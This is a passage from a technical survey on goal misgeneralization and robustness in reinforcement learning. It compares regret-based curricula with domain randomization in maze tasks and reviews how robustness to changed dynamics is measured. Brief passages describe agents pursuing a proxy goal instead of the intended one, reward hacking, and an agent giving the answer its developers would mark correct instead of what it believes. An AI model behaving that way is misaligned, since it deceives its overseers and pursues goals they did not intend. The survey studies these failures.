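In the third task, opening each chest earns a reward and uses up one key. If an agent trained with few keys learned to pick up every key it saw, it would waste time collecting unnecessary keys when they are plentiful.

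The agents that failed did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills and were pursuing the wrong goal. Low scores alone would not have shown this, because agents unable to navigate unfamiliar mazes could also score low.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They tested each regret method with two estimates of the best achievable return, the highest return seen so far in the level and the exact value from a program that solves the level. With cheese in the corner, all the regret methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%.

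ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every positive share tested. In the two cheese tasks, the published training settings imply that at a share of 1 in 100,000, the random generator produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run. ACCEL could turn these into many more by changing the walls and the mouse's starting position, but not the cheese's position. The other regret methods did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. Even policies with high average scores sometimes failed to find the cheese in certain positions, so these were not true minimax-regret policies.

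The regret methods took roughly twice as long to train, because they also ran the agent in some levels only to evaluate those levels. This extra computation does not explain their whole advantage. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the longer training gradually fixed the failure, as one would expect from the theorem if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. When the share was lower, the agents remained less robust than those that most regret methods produced in 200 million steps.

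In keys and chests, however, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best return from experience. Suppose an agent has never opened more than one chest in a level where it could open three. The highest return seen so far is about 1, so the estimated regret is close to zero although the true regret is about 2. ACCEL drops the level and fills its buffer with edited copies of levels that matter less. Making these copies helped when the estimates were exact, but here it probably made the errors more harmful. The exact method avoided the problem by checking 21,600 orders for collecting keys and chests in each level, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most realistic environments.

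### Why agents learn the proxy at all

The average-case theorem shows that training may end at a proxy policy, but not why it would end there rather than at another policy with nearly the same average. One influence is how the agent perceives the two goals. In the dish task, the agent's input repeated the dish's position in six channels and gave the cheese's position in one. When the dish also had one channel, even domain randomization was fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. Extra dish channels made domain randomization much more prone to failure but barely affected the regret methods. The 1% threshold in the table therefore depends on a design choice that deliberately favoured the proxy.

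Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect of salience in agents trained to reach a coloured shape in a maze. In mazes with unfamiliar pairs of objects, the agents' choices depended more on shape than on colour. After training switched to a new target, the agents still preferred features of the old one. If proxy goals persist in the same way, distinguishing levels may help less when they first appear late in training. Brown and Young did not test regret-based training.

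The order in which agents learn behaviours may also matter. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on average return, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a uniformly random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Their theory predicts this progression from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The agent went through a corner-seeking stage even though most training levels distinguished the cheese from the corner, and stopping training at that stage would have left it seeking the corner. This study shares an author with the original experiments, which no independent group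 seems to have repeated yet.

### What the guarantee requires

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is a strong assumption, because designers tend to check rewards in common situations. Suppose a programming error rewards the dish instead of the cheese whenever the two are apart. Domain randomization would rarely sample these levels, but a regret-maximizing chooser would select them repeatedly and teach the agent to go to the dish. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes, as future work, minimizing the largest regret over possible correlations between the specified and true rewards.

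The simulator must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so no method could learn the intended goal reliably when the generator produced only ordinary levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese, ACCEL could prevent the failure even with such a generator. A designer therefore has to vary the feature that the proxy relies on, perhaps without knowing which one it is. The variation need not cover everything the agent will meet. In some runs, regret methods trained with the cheese only in a region around the corner still learned to find it anywhere in the maze.

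For some pairs of goals, no training environment rewards the intended goal more than the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that answers questions about facts its developers cannot observe. The agent could report what it believes or give the answer that the developers would mark as correct. Both strategies can earn full reward when the marking is right, but when it is wrong, the reward favours the second. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Searching for high-regret levels doesn't remove this problem, because the search measures regret with the same feedback.

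Another premise is that the policy can see which level it is in. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, as in the T-mazes with a hidden goal. The bound on the loss in deployment then grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve minus the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve in deployment. Suppose every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one level, but some policy has zero regret in all the deployment levels. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the theorem then allows a loss of 0.52, so the mouse could ignore the cheese half the time. Beukman and colleagues' refinement addresses this problem, but the three grid-world tasks don't test it because the agent sees the whole maze.

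Finally, the adversary has to find levels with nearly the highest regret. If the regret of the levels it chooses is always within $\eta$ of the highest, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\eta$. A small $\eta$ loosens the bound only slightly, but an adversary that never finds a distinguishing level can miss the corner policy's entire regret of 0.98, which makes the bound useless. Training a separate policy for each candidate environment, as a method called FARR does, measures regret more reliably, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires a lot of training for tasks that take many interactions to learn.

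Even a reliable bound on regret does not show whether an agent does more good than harm, because regret measures only the shortfall from the optimum. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise this problem in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* and propose comparing the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose that doing without the agent is worth 0.5. An agent that earns 0.6 where 0.9 is possible improves on that, while one that earns 0.4 where 0.7 is possible makes things worse, yet both have a regret of 0.3.

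## Measuring robustness to changed dynamics

Planners can compute an exact worst-case return only for fairly small problems with suitable uncertainty sets. For a neural network that controls a simulated robot, researchers estimate the worst-case return by testing the policy under many different dynamics. The estimate depends heavily on which dynamics they try and how they summarize the returns.

### The usual protocol

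Most studies of changed dynamics follow roughly these steps:

1. Train the policy at the simulator's nominal settings or over a stated range of settings.
2. Freeze the policy, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. Pick a few physical parameters, such as mass and friction, and several values of each. Every combination is one cell of a grid.
4. Run several episodes in each cell and average their returns.
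5. Report the return in the nominal cell, the mean over all cells and the lowest cell average.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds for training.

In this invented grid, each cell gives the average return of policy A, then that of policy B.

| Friction | Light robot | Nominal mass | Heavy robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 / 65 | 70 / 70 | 10 / 40 |
| Nominal | 95 / 80 | 100 / 80 | 80 / 75 |
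| High | 90 / 75 | 95 / 75 | 75 / 70 |

Policy A has the higher nominal return (100 against 80) and the higher mean (75 against 70), but policy B has the higher worst return (40 against 10). Repeating a condition can reverse the order of the means, as with the split road in the opening section. With three low-friction rows like this one, B would also have the higher mean.

### What the main suites perturb

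Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built an early suite in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulation, including delays, scarce data, safety constraints and partial observation, and built most of them into simulated control tasks. They trained two strong algorithms with five seeds on four tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. When they combined several obstacles, both algorithms failed quickly, even though each perturbation was mild. The agents usually trained under the same difficulties they were tested on, so the results mostly show how hard it is to learn under such conditions, rather than how well a frozen policy performs after a change.

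The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the protocol above. It provides six MuJoCo tasks, each with a set of one, two or (in most tasks) three uncertain parameters and an evenly spaced test grid. The ranges are wide. The mass of the ant's front left leg, normally 0.04, ranges from 0.01 to 3.0, which is 75 times the standard value. The hopper's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes its standard value of 3.53, so a policy trained only on the standard hopper is always tested on torso masses it has not seen.

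Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium covers more kinds of disruption, with over 60 tasks in control, robot manipulation, safe reinforcement learning and multi-agent cooperation. A disruption can alter the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. It can be random noise, an adversary's attack, a change to the robot's body or an outside disturbance such as wind, and it can occur at every step or only occasionally.

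Two libraries appeared in 2026. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms with tests that also include delays and changes of appearance. Chen, Hu and colleagues describe the other library, *RoAd-RL* (2026), as focused on attacks on observations and on defences that work after training.

### Where robust methods won and lost

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five tasks with three uncertain parameters each. They trained each method for five million steps with ten seeds. The methods all build on TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. NR-MDP is the version of Tessler and colleagues' action-robust method that blends the policy's action with an adversary's. The task columns show the worst returns on the grid. The last two columns show averages over the tasks, on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

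| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid stand-up | Walker | Worst, scaled | Mean, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 | −546 | 69 | 64,577 | 114 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 20 | 2,211 | 245 | 64,887 | 1,318 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 2,032 | 274 | 71,901 | 2,214 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 960 | −212 | 170 | 67,822 | 360 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −745 | −819 | 6 | 48,318 | 16 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

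M2TD3 has the highest worst return on four of the five tasks, but the differences between seeds are large. Its lead over domain randomization is almost ten standard errors on Ant, slightly under two on Walker, and about half a standard error on Hopper and humanoid stand-up. Domain randomization has the highest mean return on all five tasks, and its lead over M2TD3 is clear on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. RARL's worst return is below domain randomization's on three tasks. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but both of its tables of worst returns agree with the figures here.) RARL's mean return is also below plain TD3's on the same three tasks. NR-MDP has a lower worst return than TD3 on every task.

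The scaled averages can be misleading because scaling divides by the gap between TD3 and M2TD3. On humanoid stand-up, that gap is less than half of TD3's standard deviation across seeds, so small differences look big. NR-MDP scores −2.22 on this task, and excluding it would raise the method's average from −0.58 to about −0.18.

In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues tested standard and robust algorithms on different tasks, so the results do not show which group is better. They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise in the observations or actions. Performance fell quickly as the standard deviation rose to 0.1 and 0.15, particularly if the noise began only after training. OMPO, a robust algorithm designed for shifting dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied on Ant or when the hopper's torso and foot changed length. Three other robust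 algorithms, RSC, ATLA and DBC, were tested on opening a door whose distance and handle height varied together, and RSC held up best. In a test of safe reinforcement learning, PCRPO did better with disturbances than without them.

Chen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 20 algorithms under 220 changed conditions, with five seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On the walking and running tasks, they multiplied gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by factors from 0.6 to 1.4. They rescaled returns so that 0 and 100 matched two fixed reference returns, often those of a random policy and an expert. Robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points under the smallest changes and by 5.1 under the largest. These are averages over conditions, so they do not measure worst-case return.

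Some of that lead comes from the base algorithms that the robust methods build on. To separate this from the effect of the robust methods themselves, the table also compares each one with its own base algorithm, where the library includes it.

| Type of robust method | Gain over all standard methods | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
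| Online, varied training environments | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The offline methods that generate possible futures look best in the first column, but their gain shrinks by about three-quarters when the comparison uses the same base algorithm. In the online setting, part of the gain may come from longer training. ATLA and its extension ATLA-SA, which train against an adversary that alters observations, trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for the PPO baseline. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it.

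When they tested disturbances separately on the hopper, a method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it would do best. ATLA-SA performed best under disturbed actions as well as disturbed observations, while domain randomization with SAC performed best under changed dynamics and delays. When they combined several disturbances, the strongest online method and the strongest offline one both fell below half their nominal scores. However, some of the combined ranges were extreme, and in one task a robot arm's links could weigh up to 32 times the nominal amount.

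### Why the lowest score on a grid can mislead

A grid contains only some of the possible environments, so the lowest true return on it is never below the true worst case and is usually above it. Adding points to the grid never raises this minimum. Suppose a policy returns 80 except at friction values between 0.62 and 0.68, where the agent falls over and the return is 20. A grid that starts at 0.5 with steps of 0.1 has points at 0.6 and 0.7 but none in between. Halving the step adds a point at 0.65, and the lowest return on the grid drops from 80 to 20.

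If the return changes by at most $L$ per unit of friction and neighbouring points are $h$ apart, the true worst return within the grid's range is at most $Lh/2$ below the lowest return on the grid. But no useful $L$ exists for a robot that stays upright at one friction value and falls at a slightly lower one. A finer grid also requires many more evaluations. With three parameters, going from ten values of each to twenty raises the number of cells from 1,000 to 8,000.

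Noise pushes the score in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy's true return is 100 in all 1,000 cells, single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 20, and the tester runs five episodes per cell. Each cell average has a standard error of about 9, and the lowest of the 1,000 will typically be around 71. With 8,000 cells, it would be around 66. A worst score that falls as the grid grows can therefore reflect a real weakness, noise or both. To separate them, the tester can pick the worst cell from one set of episodes and measure its return with new ones. Averaging over the worst tenth of cells, similar to the tail-based scoring in *No Regrets*, reduces the effect of noise, but in this example it would still give about 84 instead of the true 100.

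Averaging returns across training runs before taking the minimum can hide each policy's worst case. Suppose ten seeds produce ten policies, each of which earns 0 in a different cell and 100 elsewhere. The lowest cell average is 90, but each policy has a worst return of 0. Someone who will deploy one of these policies needs the minimum for each policy, and five or ten minima give only a rough idea of the worst return another training run would produce.

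### Adversaries that are too weak

Testers can also use an adversary instead of a grid to search for bad conditions, but the result depends on how strong the adversary is and what it can change. Zouitine and colleagues ran each NR-MDP policy against the adversary it had trained with, which disturbs the policy's actions. On HalfCheetah, the policies had an average return of 10,990 in this test, but their worst return on the grid of masses and frictions was −819. A high return against the training adversary was therefore almost no evidence of robustness to changes in mass or friction.

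Gu and colleagues used a large language model as an adversary. It received the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false observation. These observations hurt PPO on Ant more than uniform random noise within the same numerical limits. But the language model did not learn from the policy's failures, so an adversary trained against that particular policy might do more damage. Chen and colleagues' tests include an attack that searches for the observation that most changes the policy's action, which may not be the one that most lowers its return.

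A stronger test is to train new adversaries against the frozen policy, as Pinto and coauthors did for RARL, and report the policy's lowest return against any of them.

### Advance knowledge of the test

In the RRLS comparison, domain randomization and M2TD3 train on parameters from the range that the grid later covers, while NR-MDP trains around the standard model. The test therefore measures the benefit of knowing the right range as well as the quality of each algorithm. In RobustRLlib's walking and running tasks, domain randomization varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by up to 10% in training. The main test changed the same three quantities by up to 40%. Although these changes were larger, domain randomization's designers still knew which parameters to vary.

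Knowing the range of test conditions does not guarantee a better policy. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that wide training ranges did not consistently beat narrower ones, even when only the wide ranges overlapped the test conditions. On the finger-spin task, training on a narrow range worked well although every shifted test condition lay outside it. A wider range makes the training problem harder, which can outweigh the benefit of the extra coverage.

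Chen and colleagues separate these cases in their task with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Of the task's 31 test conditions, 2 are nominal, 6 lie inside a reference training range, 18 lie on the boundary of that range and 5 lie beyond it. For example, some methods trained with contact friction between 0.2 and 1.1, and the test lowered it to 0.1.

### When a low score is a good score

A raw return does not show how much better another policy could have done. On the hopper, M2TD3's average return over the grid was 1,193, but its worst was 274. The policy is almost optimal in that worst cell if the best possible return there is 280, but it has failed if the best is 2,000. To estimate the gap, the tester can train a specialist policy in that cell. The specialist's return is a lower bound on the best possible return, so subtracting the original policy's return from it gives a lower bound on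 regret. Training a specialist for all 1,000 cells would usually take too much compute, but it is feasible for a few of the worst.

Some studies instead report how far the return drops from its nominal value. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) does this under an attack that picks the next state with the lowest estimated value within a fixed radius. At the largest radius, the proposed method lost 37.9% of its return, and two earlier methods lost 73.6% and 84.0%. The percentage is informative only alongside the nominal return, because a policy whose return is equally low everywhere shows no drop. The attack may also miss the worst next state if its value estimates are inaccurate.

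High task scores can also come with unsafe behaviour. In RobustRLlib, two policies each opened a drawer with a simulated Franka arm in about 99.6% of episodes. The policy trained by a method that penalizes uncertain safety outcomes stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while the one trained by ordinary domain randomization exceeded the limit in every episode.

### Evidence from physical robots

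All these suites run in simulation. A simulator can test a policy under thousands of combinations of mass and friction, but it includes only the effects its designers modeled. Tests on a physical robot cover far fewer conditions but include effects the designers may have left out, such as loose joints and hot motors.

Some of the methods have worked on hardware, including the robust value iteration described earlier. Zouitine and colleagues cite the robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's Cube as an example of domain randomization in practice. These successes do not show whether the suites' rankings would hold on real machines. Testing this would require running the same frozen policies in the suites and on real machines, then comparing the rankings.

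Chen and colleagues used a real robot to check whether their test conditions were realistic. They adapted a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements to the task of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The robot's logs showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of 0.020 radians. Both match the second of the four test levels, so the two harder levels go beyond the conditions measured on that robot. At the largest changes tested, the policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33% with blurred images. A test that varied only mass and friction would miss this weakness. The scores measure how closely a simulated robot followed recorded demonstrations, not whether a real one inserted the battery.

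Physical tests are usually too small to rule out rare failures. Even after 20 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

### What a convincing evaluation reports

- The training and test ranges for every method, with separate results inside and outside the training range.
- Nominal, mean and worst returns for each training seed, with the number of episodes behind them.
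- Comparisons with the same base algorithm without the robust component, and with domain randomization over the same range, all with equal training time.
- The worst return after a finer search and after training new adversaries against the frozen policy, measured on fresh episodes.
- The best return that a specialist achieves in the worst conditions found.
- Violations of safety limits, separately from return.
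- For physical tests, the number of trials and failures, and whether policies rank in the same order as in simulation.
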